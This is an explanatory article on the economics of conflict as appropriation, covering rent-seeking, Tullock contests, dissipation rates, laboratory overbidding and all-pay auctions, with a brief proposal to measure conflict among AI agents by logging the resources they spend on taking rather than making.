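# Conflict as appropriation: contests, rent dissipation and the line between waste and competition among AI agents

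## What does it mean to define conflict as taking rather than making?

Economists who study conflict divide the uses of resources into production and appropriation. Production adds to the total that people have, as when someone grows grain or writes a useful program. Appropriation gains or keeps a share of what already exists, or of what other people make. Theft and extortion are appropriation, and so are lobbying for a monopoly and guarding a warehouse against thieves. One tradition uses this division to define conflict, saying that agents are in conflict to the extent that they spend resources on taking things from each other. This definition depends on what the parties spend, not on how the dispute ends or what they ultimately want.

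A small example shows why the time used in a conflict matters more than the amount seized. Two farmers, A and B, each have ten hours a day and grow one sack of grain an hour. If both farm all day, they produce 20 sacks. Suppose that A instead spends two hours breaking into B's barn and takes five sacks. A has grown eight and ends the day with 13, while B has grown ten and ends with five. Five sacks changed hands, but the total fell by only two, the sacks A would have grown during the burglary. The next day B spends three hours guarding the barn, and A spends two hours failing to get in. A ends that day's work with eight sacks and B with seven, so the loss is five sacks even though nothing was stolen. The amount seized is a poor measure of the loss, which in this example was larger on the day when nothing was taken.

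### The burglar's time and the owner's locks

The American economist Gordon Tullock made this argument in 1967, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. He wanted to explain why studies had found hardly any damage from monopolies and tariffs, which economists had long deplored. Those studies counted only deadweight loss, roughly the value of the trades that no longer happen because the price is too high. They left out the extra money that the remaining customers paid the monopolist because it was a transfer, which moves money from one party to another without using anything up. Two of the resulting estimates, which Tullock reproduced in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003), put the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07 percent and 0.01 percent of gross national product.

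Harvey Leibenstein suggested in 1966 that firms protected from competition become inefficient and let their costs rise. Tullock doubted that owners would pass up profits they could spend, and proposed that the missing profits had been spent on obtaining the protection. For example, a firm might be able to gain a monopoly profit of $100 by investing $99 to force out its competitors. Proper accounts would then show a profit of one dollar, and a statistician who looked only at profits would conclude that the monopoly hardly matters.

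Theft belonged in Tullock's article because it clearly involves spending on both sides, by the prospective thief and the prospective victim. He thought a full account of monopoly should likewise include whatever consumers spend trying to block it. The *American Economic Review* rejected the paper as wrong, and its referee advised cutting the part about theft. The *Journal of Political Economy* rejected it because the ideas were already well known, and the *Southern Economic Journal* because they were wrong. The *Western Economic Journal* accepted it and added "Theft" to the title.

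*The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner, 1974) argues that the chance to take other people's wealth draws resources into theft and then into protection against it. The social cost of theft is the opportunity cost of those resources, or what they would have yielded in their best other use. According to an Econlib article, workers leave dishwashing for burglary only while burglary pays better, and the returns to burglary fall as easy targets run out and owners install alarms.

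Cowen and Tabarrok, in *The Opportunity Costs of Rent Seeking*, reduce the accounting to one line. The victim loses goods worth C, the thief gains goods worth C, and the thief gives up time and tools worth L:

C − C + L = L

In the first day of the barn example, C is five sacks and L is two. The line covers only the thief's side, so it leaves out B's three hours of guarding on the second day. Cowen and Tabarrok then assume perfect competition among thieves, so that burglary pays no better than honest work. Under that assumption L equals C, and the value of the loot is an indirect estimate of the resources spent on getting it. This is useful because loot is often easier to count than burglars' hours. But the estimate depends entirely on the assumption about competition, and in the barn example it would be too low by a factor of two and a half.

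Cowen and Tabarrok also correct Tullock's 1989 argument that the true cost of theft is about double because society loses both the resources the burglar uses and the plumbing he could have done instead. They reply that a single burglar who turns to plumbing collects the full value of the plumbing in wages, so the rest of society gains only the resources that burglary no longer consumes. If many burglars switched, plumbing would become cheaper and customers would gain too. Cowen and Tabarrok count only what the extra plumbing is worth to customers beyond what they pay for it, rather than its full value as Tullock did, and the size of this gain depends on how strongly demand for plumbing responds to price. To avoid double counting, a measure of conflict should count each hour once.

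A definition of conflict by its inputs covers only two of the four social costs of theft that Usher (1987) lists in *Theft as a Paradigm for Departures from Efficiency*. It counts the thief's labour and the victim's defensive labour, but not the destruction of goods in the act or deadweight loss. Posner illustrates destruction with a thief who takes three radios from a house and drops one on the way out. The broken radio is a real loss, but the definition leaves it out because nobody spent it in order to win anything.

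### How rent-seeking got its name

Tullock's article did not name this kind of spending. Anne Krueger called it rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), apparently without having seen Tullock's work. A rent here is a gain above the minimum that would have induced its holder to take part, and rent-seeking is the competition to capture such gains. Krueger wrote mainly about import licences. When a government caps imports, a licence lets its holder buy at the low world price and sell at the high domestic one, so firms compete for licences.

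The form of the competition depends on how officials allocate the licences. If they allocate them in proportion to factory capacity, a firm with idle machines may still build more plant to get more licences. If they divide them among everyone who applies, too many wholesalers enter the trade and each runs at an inefficiently small size. If they decide case by case, firms spend money on trips to the capital or hire officials' relatives. Krueger remarked that most people who do these things do not see themselves as rent seekers, and that few firms specialise in rent-seeking, which is usually one part of what an otherwise productive business does. Her formal model splits the labour force into farming, distribution and rent-seeking. The total is fixed, so each worker engaged in rent-seeking leaves one fewer for farming or distribution.

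Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds in India came to 7.3 percent of national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences in Turkey came to about 15 percent of gross national product in 1968. These figures measure the value of the rents, which equals the waste only if competitors together spend as much pursuing the rents as the rents are worth. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, reports them as the shares of output that each country lost to rent-seeking, which is more than the data support.

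Bribes are harder to classify. Tollison treats a bribe as a transfer, since the official gains what the firm loses, and so leaves it out of the cost of rent-seeking. Krueger had already pointed out that if bribes make government posts lucrative, people will compete for them by acquiring degrees they would not otherwise want or by staying unemployed while they wait for an opening. The bribe is still a transfer, but an account that considers only the bribe misses the years candidates spend competing, which are not transferred to anyone.

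### From Pareto to a definition of conflict

The distinction between making and taking is older than Tullock. In 1906 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto wrote that human effort goes either into producing and transforming goods or into the "appropriation of goods produced by others". For a long time economists did little work on appropriation. According to *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), Trygve Haavelmo was the first to model the choice between production and appropriation, in 1954. He thought that appropriation mattered for understanding economic development, but his work on it had no discernible impact, although his work in statistics transformed economics. Interest revived from about 1990, largely through Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman.

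In the rent-seeking literature, rivals compete for a prize such as a licence, whose value the government fixes. In Hirshleifer's models of production and appropriation, they fight over what they themselves make, so an hour spent on taking also shrinks the amount there is to take.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe what conflicts have in common in terms of how inputs combine. In ordinary production, inputs work together, as when a better oven helps a baker make more bread. In conflict, each side uses its inputs against the other's, so one side's extra guns make the other side's guns less effective. The outcome is a win for one side and a loss for the other, rather than a product.

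*Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) defines conflict as an interaction in which two or more parties choose costly inputs that are "adversarially combined against one another". By this definition, two states that arm but never fight are in conflict, and so are two companies that pay lawyers to argue over a patent.

They then define a narrower category, pure conflict, by adding a second condition, that the inputs have no positive externalities on third parties. An externality is a benefit or cost that falls on someone other than those who chose the action. Sport meets the first condition but not the second, because athletes exert themselves against each other and the audience enjoys the result. Similarly, in a promotion race inside a company, one employee's extra work lowers a colleague's chances, but the company gains to the extent that the work is productive. Corchón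 concludes in *The theory of contests* that someone concerned with social welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights and might subsidise many contests in research and development.

The second condition is a matter of degree. Skaperdas and Vaidya concede that almost any economic activity has some effect on outsiders. Litigation and lobbying can help bring out the truth, which has social value, but the tobacco industry used lobbying to spread deliberate misinformation. Partly for this reason, they say little about whether non-violent conflict leaves society worse off overall.

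Their definition also doesn't exactly match the distinction between taking and making. The promotion race counts as conflict even when every hour of it goes into useful work. On a strict reading, A's first burglary does not count, because B slept through it and chose no costly input. Counting appropriation directly reverses both answers. The employee's useful work is production, even if it hurts a colleague's prospects, and A's two hours in the barn are appropriation whether or not B resists.

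### The vocabulary of contests

The basic model in this field is the contest, a situation in which rivals spend resources they cannot get back in order to improve their chance, or share, of a prize. The prize, written V, is whatever they compete for: a piece of land, a public contract, political office. Effort is whatever a contestant spends on winning, which may be money, labour, time or computation. The contest success function is the formula that turns everyone's efforts into each contestant's chance of winning. In the simplest version, A's chance is A's effort divided by the total:

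chance that A wins = A's effort / (A's effort + B's effort)

If A exerts 30 units of effort and B exerts 10, A wins with probability 30/40, or 75 percent. A more general version first raises each effort to a power r, called the decisiveness of the contest. The higher r is, the more a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. With r = 2, the same efforts give A a chance of 900/1,000, or 90 percent. With r = 0, effort makes no difference and each side has a 50 percent chance. Corchón notes that the result can also be read as a division of the prize, so that A receives 75 percent of the land for certain rather than a 75 percent chance of all of it.

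Economists predict what contestants will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose V is 100, r is 1, and each side's effort is 10. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 50 − 10 = 40. This is not an equilibrium, because if A doubles its effort to 20, its chance of winning rises to two thirds and its expected gain to about 47. B's expected gain drops to about 23.

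Both sides would do better to spend nothing and toss a coin, which would give each an expected 50. Economists therefore call the outcome in which each spends 10 Pareto-inefficient, meaning that some feasible alternative is better for at least one party and worse for none. But the coin toss is not an equilibrium either, because if B spends nothing, A can win the whole prize by spending a penny. Each side therefore has a reason to break the agreement unless something outside the contest enforces it.

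### Two measures

One measure of appropriation is the dissipation rate, which is the total effort spent on a prize divided by the prize's value. Tullock's firm, which invests $99 to gain $100, has a dissipation rate of 0.99. In Tollison's example, ten rent seekers each spend $10,000 pursuing rents worth $100,000, so the rate is 1 and the group has no net gain. If each had spent $3,000, the rate would have been 0.3.

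The appropriation share is the fraction of an agent's or group's resources spent on appropriation. On the first day in the barn example, the two farmers had 20 hours between them and A spent two on burglary, so the pair's share was 10 percent. On the second day, A's two hours and B's three raised it to 25 percent. A's individual share was 20 percent on both days, while B's rose from zero to 30 percent.

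The two ratios can differ widely. If Tullock's firm has a budget of $1 million, the $99 it spends dissipates nearly the whole prize but is only about 0.01 percent of its resources. A high dissipation rate means that a particular prize was hardly worth fighting over, whereas a high appropriation share means that conflict uses much of the agents' resources. Worldwide, military budgets roughly measure one component of the appropriation share. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite an estimate of about 2.3 percent of world output in 2023, compared with typical estimates of 0.01 to 0.2 percent of output for the deadweight loss from trade restrictions.

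Military budgets include defence, and so does the appropriation share, because guarding is spending to keep a share. Tollison objects to treating such spending as waste. In a town with burglars, a lock protects property and makes it more productive, so the money is wasted only if the town could feasibly do without locks. That is a fair point about waste, but the appropriation share classifies spending by its purpose. B's three hours guarding the barn were sensible, but they count as appropriation because they went into keeping grain rather than growing it.

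The definition is practical for AI agents because an operator can log the resources an agent uses, such as processor time, money and calls to other programs. An observer who can sort those resources into making and taking can estimate the amount of conflict without first establishing what the agent wants, which is difficult for present-day models. Research agendas on cooperation among AI systems have instead defined conflict by its inefficient outcome, so the appropriation definition is for now only a proposal in this field. Its main weakness is that taking can be recorded as making. When Krueger's manufacturers built plant they did not need in order to qualify for licences, their accounts would have shown an investment in production.

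## How much of a prize is used up in a Tullock contest?

In the simplest contest, two equal rivals for a prize worth 100 each raise their effort to 25 units, so together they use up half the prize. Ten rivals use up 90 percent of it. Both figures come from Gordon Tullock's 1980 model, which gives the dissipation rate for any number of equal rivals.

### The equilibrium, step by step

If there are n contestants and contestant i exerts effort x_i, the contest success function is

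p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

Here p_i is i's chance of winning and r is the decisiveness of the contest. When r is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of effort is one ticket, and experimenters call it a lottery contest. The standard version assumes that a unit of effort costs one unit of money, that everyone values the prize at V, and that contestants are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain.

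Take one contestant who exerts x while each of the n − 1 others exerts y. This contestant's expected gain is

V · x^r / (x^r + (n − 1)y^r) − x

More effort pays as long as an extra unit adds more than one unit to the expected winnings. At the best choice it adds exactly one:

V · r · x^(r−1) · (n − 1)y^r / (x^r + (n − 1)y^r)² = 1

Because the contestants are identical, each exerts the same effort in equilibrium, so y equals x. Substituting x for y cancels most of the powers and leaves r(n − 1)V / (n²x) = 1. Each contestant's effort is therefore

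x = r(n − 1)V / n²

Multiplying by n gives the total effort, and dividing that by V gives the dissipation rate:

dissipation rate = r(n − 1) / n

With V = 100 and r = 1, the results are:

| Contestants | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Each new contestant leads the others to reduce their effort, but total effort still rises. An observer watching just one of the 100 contestants would see very little effort, even though together they use up nearly the entire prize.

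The fraction of the prize that is wasted does not depend on the prize's size, because a prize ten times as large attracts ten times the effort. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) studies people who take costly actions to prove their ability, as when job candidates collect qualifications. In the simplest version of its tournament, with one prize and abilities spread evenly, the candidates waste (n − 1)/n of the prize, the same share that Tullock's formula gives for r = 1. Waste rises with the number of candidates and falls with the number of prizes.

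The contest's decisiveness, r, matters as much as the number of contestants. If r falls from 1 to 0.5, two rivals exert 12.5 each and use up a quarter of the prize. Effort rises with r, but only up to a limit. Each contestant expects to gain V/n − x, or V(n − r(n − 1))/n². This is negative once r exceeds n/(n − 1), and a contestant who expects a loss would do better to exert nothing. The formula therefore holds for r up to 2 with two rivals and up to about 1.11 with ten. At the limit, the contestants use up the whole prize. Beyond it, there is no equilibrium in which all n contestants choose the same definite effort. With three or more contestants, some can still choose definite efforts while the rest exert nothing, if r is at most 2. Above 2, contestants have to randomise, as they do when the highest effort always wins.

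Being able to exert no effort also limits waste. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, point out that no contestant accepts an expected loss when staying idle costs nothing. Adding up the contestants' expected gains then shows that total effort cannot exceed the prize when each contestant picks a definite effort rather than randomizing.

### Unequal rivals waste less

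The best reply to a rival's effort first rises and then falls. In the two-person contest with V = 100 and r = 1, the best reply to an effort of y is √(100y) − y, which is largest when both contestants exert 25. The best reply to 10 is 21.6, and the best reply to 21.6 is 24.9, so if the contestants keep replying to each other, both efforts soon approach 25. But the best reply to 64 is only 16, and the best reply to 100 is zero.

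Now suppose A values the prize at 100 and B values it at 50. The condition for A's best choice is 100 · B's effort / (total effort)² = 1, and B's is 50 · A's effort / (total effort)² = 1. Solving these gives an effort of 22.2 for A and 11.1 for B, a total of 33.3. Because A exerts twice as much effort as B, A wins two times in three.

Both exert less effort than they would against a rival with the same valuation. B exerts 11.1 instead of 12.5 because A's larger effort makes an extra unit of B's less productive. A exerts 22.2 instead of 25 because B is easier to beat. Economists call this the discouragement effect. With unequal valuations, the dissipation rate depends on which valuation we divide by. The total effort of 33.3 is a third of what the prize is worth to A and two thirds of what it is worth to B. The average valuation, weighted by each contestant's chance of winning, is 83.3, which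 gives a rate of 40 percent.

Unequal skill has a similar effect. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, both rivals value the prize equally but one gets more out of each unit of spending. If that rival is twice as effective, the dissipation rate falls from 50 to 44 percent. If the advantage is nine to one, each spends only 9 on a prize of 100, so the rate is 18 percent, and it approaches zero as the advantage grows further.

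Corchón shows that a contestant who values the prize at more than about 2.4 times the rival's valuation expects to gain more from the contest than from tossing a fair coin for the prize. With valuations of 100 and 40, for instance, the first contestant expects 51 from competing and 50 from the coin, and so would refuse the coin toss. Both contestants would still prefer to skip the effort and draw lots with the same odds that the contest gives them.

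Some potential contestants stay out altogether. Suppose that two contestants who each value the prize at 100 are already exerting 50 units of effort between them. A newcomer's first unit of effort gives roughly a one-in-fifty chance of winning, so it is worthwhile only to someone who values the prize at more than 50. Because those with lower valuations stay out, there is a limit to how far inequality can reduce waste in a large field. Cornes and Hartley show that when there are many contestants of every type, the most effective type makes nearly all the effort, so the contest is again among equals.

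### Why do people spend so little on large prizes?

Before Tullock's model, economists including Krueger and Posner had argued that free entry would raise spending until it equalled the rent. Tullock objected that this argument can "explain too much", because in many real cases spending seemed to fall well short of the rent. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, call this gap the Tullock paradox. Their example is lobbying, where people often spend very little to contest very valuable rents.

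Few contestants, low decisiveness and inequality all help to explain the gap, as does the fact that lobbies are groups. Suppose that two groups of ten people want opposite laws, and that each person values the preferred law at 100. A member who contributes one unit bears the whole cost but receives only a tenth of the group's benefit, so each member has a reason to let the others pay. Corchón finds that, with constant costs, a group's total effort does not depend on its size. Each group of ten therefore spends 25, as a single person would. The total is 50, while the winning group gains 1,000, so the dissipation rate is 5 percent. Dickson and colleagues list other explanations that economists have offered, including risk aversion and uncertainty about the number of contestants.

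But a low dissipation rate may leave out the cost of entering, which should be counted if it is what keeps the number of contestants small. Suppose that taking part means giving up work that would have paid 25. With r = 1 and a prize of 100, two contestants each expect to gain 25 net of effort, so two enter and a third stays out. Together they exert effort worth 50 and forgo 50 in income, which uses up the entire prize. If the forgone work would have paid only 1, ten enter, exert effort worth 90 and forgo 10, which again adds up to 100.

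The total isn't always exactly 100, because contestants come in whole numbers. If entry costs 12, two enter, because a third would expect to gain only 11.1 before paying to enter. They use up 50 in effort and 24 in entry costs, which leaves 26. Cornes and Hartley prove that the remainder shrinks towards zero as entry costs fall, even when decisiveness is low. With r = 0.5, effort never exceeds half of V, however many contestants there are. But if entry costs 1, 50 contestants enter, and they use up 49 in effort and 50 in entry costs, for a total of 99.

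This is a strong reply to the paradox, but it applies only when entry uses up something real, such as time spent away from productive work. An entry fee that contestants pay to an organiser does not count, because it is a transfer. The reply also does not explain contests that have few rivals for some other reason, such as a law that admits only two parties to a dispute.

The number of contestants also depends on what people could earn elsewhere in the economy. In Corchón's version, people choose between competing for the prize and producing something. If production pays 4, a prize of 100 attracts five contestants, and if it pays 1, the same prize attracts ten. When production pays less, more people therefore turn to appropriation, even though the prize and the rules are unchanged.

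### What costs, tastes and confidence do to the rate

The basic model gives every unit of effort the same cost. Often the next unit costs more than the last, as when lawyers work through the night. If the cost of effort is x^γ with γ above 1, and r is 1, the formula of Dickson and colleagues reduces to

dissipation rate = (n − 1) / (γn)

Two rivals with γ = 2 use up 25 percent of the prize rather than 50. Rising costs have the same effect as lower decisiveness. If effort is measured by what it costs, a contest with γ = 2 and r = 1 is identical to one with constant costs and r = 0.5. Measuring the dissipation rate therefore requires knowing what the effort cost, not just how many hours or messages went into it.

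Dickson and colleagues focus more on how contestants value the prize. They suppose that each extra dollar of winnings matters less than the one before, and that the cost of effort is subtracted separately. Contestants then spend a larger share of a small prize than of a large one. In one example, where satisfaction grows with the square root of the winnings, a fourfold increase in the prize halves the dissipation rate. Sufficiently small prizes attract more spending than they are worth. This would explain why lobbyists appear to underspend while participants in laboratory experiments, who play for small sums, overspend. However, the explanation depends on an assumed relationship between winnings and satisfaction, and the paper does not measure how anyone values the prize.

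Overconfidence might seem bound to make people spend more. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, show that with two rivals it does the opposite. In their model, each contestant believes that its own effort counts λ times as much as it really does. With r = 1, each exerts

λ(n − 1)V / (λ + n − 1)²

If two rivals compete for a prize of 100 and each overrates its own effort by a factor of two (λ = 2), they exert 22.2 each instead of 25, because each thinks it is comfortably ahead. With many contestants, the same bias can raise effort because it makes a long shot look worth pursuing. Six accurate contestants exert 83 in total, but if λ is 1.5, they exert about 107. Total effort can exceed the value of the prize because contestants who misjudge their chances can accept a bet that loses on average. Overconfidence also attracts more entrants in every case the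 model covers.

### Contests that last several rounds

Many contests consist of a series of battles. A patent dispute may run through several courts, and a candidate for an American presidential nomination has to win state after state. Extra rounds give contestants more chances to spend, but an early win can settle the contest and discourage both sides from spending more.

A best-of-three contest between two equal rivals shows both effects. Let the prize be 100 and each round a lottery contest. If each side wins one of the first two rounds, the last round is an ordinary contest in which each exerts 25 and expects to gain 25. In the second round, the leader gets 100 by winning and a position worth 25 by losing, so the round is worth 75 to the leader and only 25 to the other side. They exert 14.1 and 4.7, and the leader wins the round three times in four. Given these values, each side exerts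 16.4 in the first round. The expected total is 64, compared with 50 for a single-round contest. More than half of it comes in the first round, when neither side is ahead.

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, prove that even a very long series of rounds often does not use up the whole prize. They study two equal players under almost any rule for turning a sequence of wins into overall victory. In a tug-of-war, where a player wins by getting a set number of rounds ahead, total effort stays below a fixed fraction of the prize no matter how large the required lead is. The same is true of best-of-K contests. Once one player is far enough ahead, the other practically gives up, even if many rounds remain.

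Deng and colleagues trace this to a property they call exchangeability, meaning that the order of wins and losses makes no difference. An early win therefore keeps its full value however long the contest lasts. If victory instead goes to the first player to win K rounds in a row, a single loss wipes out a lead, so the player who is behind always has a reason to continue. As K grows, the two players use up almost the entire prize.

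In general, dissipation is almost full if and only if each player will almost certainly be in a nearly worthless position at some point before the contest ends, so any dominance must be temporary. The "if" direction holds because a player who is nearly sure to pass through such a position cannot expect to gain much at the outset. If neither player expects to gain much, nearly all of the prize must be going into effort.

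Deng and colleagues apply this to a market leader that must defend its position whenever technology shifts. The leader has a large advantage in each contest, and whoever leads after the final round takes the prize. With enough rounds and a large enough advantage, the rivals again use up nearly the whole prize. A market whose leaders are often replaced can therefore be more wasteful than one with an entrenched leader, if the effort benefits nobody else. When rivals are developing better phones or cameras, their effort does benefit others, so it may be useful competition.

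### What people do in the laboratory

Effort is hard to observe in lobbying or war, so economists test the model by paying volunteers to play it. Millner and Pratt ran the first experiment with a Tullock contest in 1989. Pairs of participants bid for a prize of $8, and both paid their bids whether they won or lost. The model predicts that each participant will bid $2. *Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) reports that the average bid was $2.24, so each pair used up an average of 56 percent of the prize instead of the predicted 50.

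In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 lottery-contest experiments and found that participants bid significantly more than the equilibrium in 28 of them. The median excess was 72 percent, and the statistically significant excesses ranged from 10 to 256 percent. Some later summaries, including Sheremeta's *Experimental Research on Contests* (2018), describe the 72 percent as an average.

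Whether bidding above the equilibrium uses up more than the prize depends on the size of the excess and the number of contestants. With two contestants, an excess of 72 percent raises the dissipation rate from 50 to 86 percent, so the average contestant still gains. With four, the same excess raises the rate from 75 to 129 percent, and the average contestant loses money. Lim, Matros and Turocy found that the excess also grows with the number of contestants, from 30 percent with two to 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. These figures imply dissipation rates of 65, 121 and 293 percent.

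Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalysed the same 30 experiments and estimated that each additional contestant raises the excess by about 20 percentage points. They also found more overbidding in experiments that people play only once than in repeated ones, which suggests that experience reduces it. But in some contests with several rounds, according to Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, the gap between actual and predicted effort did not shrink over time. Chowdhury and Marini acknowledge that the experiments they reanalysed took place in five Western countries, and that they gave small and large experiments equal weight because the original review lacked the information needed to weight them differently.

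One explanation is that people enjoy winning. In a 2010 experiment by Sheremeta, groups of four competed 30 times for a prize of 120. Participants then bid once more for a prize of zero, after being told explicitly that they would pay their bids and receive nothing for winning. More than 40 percent still bid, and those who did tended to have bid more for the real prize, with a correlation of 0.31. If the pleasure of winning is worth w, contestants behave as if the prize were V + w. For pleasure alone to produce an excess of 72 percent, winning a prize of 100 would have to bring pleasure worth another 72, which seems a lot for a laboratory game. A bid for nothing could also be a mistake, and people who are confused in one contest may well be confused in the next, so the test does not fully separate pleasure from error.

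People may also care about doing better than the others. A bid then has a second benefit, because it lowers rivals' expected earnings. Mago, Samak and Sheremeta estimated such a model from experimental data and classed 67 percent of participants as seeking a higher payoff relative to others, while 51 percent appeared to value winning for its own sake. The two motives can coexist, and either would lead people to pay to win even when the money alone does not justify it.

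The clearest test of whether error explains overbidding comes from Sheremeta, who had groups of four compete for a prize of 120 and capped bids at 60 for some groups and 40 for others. Both caps were above the equilibrium bid of 22.5, so they should not have affected fully rational participants. Bids chosen at random between zero and the cap would average half the cap, or 30 under the higher cap and 20 under the lower one. The actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0. A love of winning or a concern for rank would not explain why participants overbid under the higher cap but slightly underbid under the lower one. However, Sheremeta notes that the cap was the money participants had received for bidding, so those with the higher cap were also richer.

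Error also helps explain why overbidding grows with the number of rivals. The equilibrium bid falls as more rivals join, but the average random bid does not change. The two experiments in the review that found no significant overbidding both had low caps relative to the prize.

These errors could be mistaken beliefs about what others will do, or slips in choosing one's own bid. Sheremeta considers false beliefs the less likely cause, because in a lottery contest the best reply to a rival who bids above or below the equilibrium is to bid below it. This is true for two contestants, but with more than two, someone who underestimates the others' total has a reason to bid more. In the four-person contest just described, a participant who expected the other three to bid 45 in total, rather than 67.5, should bid 28.5. Still, people overbid even when they see their rival's bid before choosing their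 own, which supports Sheremeta's view.

Despite the excess effort, the model is usually right about whether a change will raise or lower effort. Sheremeta reports that total effort rises with the size of the prize and the number of contestants, and falls when rivals are unequal or luck matters more. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting whether a rule change will increase or reduce waste than for predicting the amount of waste.

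### The same motives under different rules

In the basic model, changing n or r changes how much of the prize is used up, even if what the contestants want stays the same. Two agents who each value a prize at 100 use up 25 of it when r is 0.5 and all of it when r is 2. If r is 1 and eight more agents with the same values join them, the total rises from 50 to 90. If conflict is defined by inputs, the ten agents are in more conflict than the two, although no one has become greedier or more hostile.

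To learn about motives, an observer therefore has to compare the share of the prize actually spent with r(n − 1)/n. In the experiment with two to nine contestants, the pairs used up 65 percent of the prize. Players who cared only about money and made no mistakes would have used up 50 percent, so only the other 15 points could reflect a taste for winning, a concern for rank or error. The comparison requires knowing r, the decisiveness of the contest, which experimenters set but outsiders usually have to estimate.

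Whoever sets the rules can also reduce conflict without changing the contestants' characters. Admitting fewer contestants lowers total spending, provided that they don't spend the savings on getting admitted. Making the outcome depend less on effort also lowers it, and capping bids can too. In Sheremeta's experiment, lowering the maximum bid from 60 to 40 cut average spending by more than a quarter among people playing the same game for the same prize.

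## What changes when the highest effort always wins?

As the decisiveness r of a Tullock contest rises, the contestant who exerts less effort becomes less likely to win, and in the limit the highest effort always wins. Economists call this limiting case an all-pay auction, because every contestant pays its own bid, win or lose. A bid can be any kind of effort. In a simple patent race, for instance, the firm that does the most research gets the patent and the others get nothing.

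Two equal rivals use up half the prize in a lottery contest. In an all-pay auction they use up all of it on average, although the amount varies widely from one round to the next.

### Why no fixed bid is stable

Suppose A and B both value a prize at 100 and both bid 40. A tie gives each an even chance, so each expects to gain 50 − 40 = 10. If A bids 41 instead, A wins for certain and gains 59. B would then do better to bid 42, A to bid 43, and so on. Once the bids approach 100, the trailing rival does better to bid nothing. The leader would then cut its bid to 1, which is enough to win, and the other would bid 2, so no pair of fixed bids is a Nash equilibrium.

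There is an equilibrium in which each contestant chooses its bid at random. Let G(x) be the probability that B bids less than x. If A bids x, A's expected gain is

100 · G(x) − x

A will randomise over a range of bids only if they all give the same expected gain. Suppose B never bids zero. A bid just above zero then costs almost nothing and almost never wins, so the expected gain from every bid in the range must be zero. This gives G(x) = x/100, so B is equally likely to choose any bid between 0 and 100. The same reasoning applies to A. A bid of 30, for example, wins 30 percent of the time, so it brings in 30 on average and costs 30.

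Each contestant bids 50 on average, so the expected total is 100, the dissipation rate is 1, and neither contestant expects a profit. For a prize of V, each draws a bid uniformly between 0 and V, and the expected total is V.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, show that this is the only equilibrium for two equal contestants. With three or more there are infinitely many, but expected total effort is V in all of them. Three contestants may each bid 33.3 on average, or one may stay out while the other two bid as they would in a two-person contest. In another equilibrium, one contestant stays out half the time and otherwise bids at least 25. Adding a third contestant therefore changes how effort is divided but not its expected total, whereas in a lottery contest it raises the total.

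### A stronger and a weaker rival

Now suppose that A values the prize at 100 and B at 50. B will never bid more than 50, so A can make sure of a gain of 50 by bidding 50 or a fraction more. Every bid that A uses in equilibrium must give that same gain:

100 · G_B(x) − x = 50, so G_B(x) = (50 + x)/100

At x = 0 this equals one half, so B bids nothing half the time and otherwise bids uniformly between 0 and 50. B's expected gain is zero, which gives 50 · G_A(x) − x = 0, so A bids uniformly between 0 and 50.

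A's average bid is 25 and B's is 12.5, for a total of 37.5. A wins whenever B stays out and half the time when B takes part, or 75 percent of the time overall. A's expected gain is 75 − 25 = 50.

The discouragement effect is much stronger in an all-pay auction than in a lottery contest. Halving B's valuation lowers total effort from 50 to 33.3 in the lottery contest, but from 100 to 37.5 in the all-pay auction. If B values the prize at only 10, total effort is 5.5 in the all-pay auction and 9.1 in the lottery contest. The all-pay auction is less wasteful whenever A's valuation is more than about 2.4 times B's.

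A third contestant with a valuation below 50 would bid nothing. One with a valuation of exactly 50 might bid, but total effort would then fall slightly, to as little as 36.2, because A bids less on average when two weaker rivals are active.

Baye and colleagues apply the model to a regulator who awards a public utility to whichever side lobbies hardest. Suppose a producer would earn a monopoly profit of 50 by winning. If a consumer organisation won instead, its members would keep that 50 and avoid a deadweight loss of another 50. The consumers therefore value winning at 100 and the producer at 50, as in the example above. Lobbying uses up 37.5 on average. The producer wins a quarter of the time, which adds an expected deadweight loss of 12.5. The total expected loss is 50, the same as the monopoly profit. The two are equal for other values too, as long as all the lobbying is waste. Within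 this model, Tullock was right that the money customers hand over to a monopolist can measure the social loss.

### Rounds that cost more than the prize

When two equal rivals bid uniformly between 0 and 100, their bids add up to more than 100 in half of all rounds. They exceed 150 in one round in eight, and could in principle reach 200. A contestant who bids 80 against a rival's 70 has made no mistake, because neither could know the other's bid. In other rounds the two bids might be 5 and 20, which would leave three quarters of the prize left over.

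Overspending is milder when the rivals are unequal. In the example with valuations of 100 and 50, neither rival bids more than 50, so together they never spend more than the 100 the prize is worth to A. In a quarter of rounds, they spend more than the 50 it is worth to B.

An estimate of the dissipation rate from observed contests is therefore more reliable when it averages over many of them. In the equal case, the total for a single round has a standard deviation of about 41, while the average over 100 rounds would usually fall within about 8 of the true figure.

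### Contests that are nearly all-pay auctions

The formula from the previous section holds for two rivals only up to r = 2. At r = 3, it gives an effort of 75 for each rival when the prize is 100, a dissipation rate of 150 percent. Tullock took this possibility seriously, although each rival would do better to stay out.

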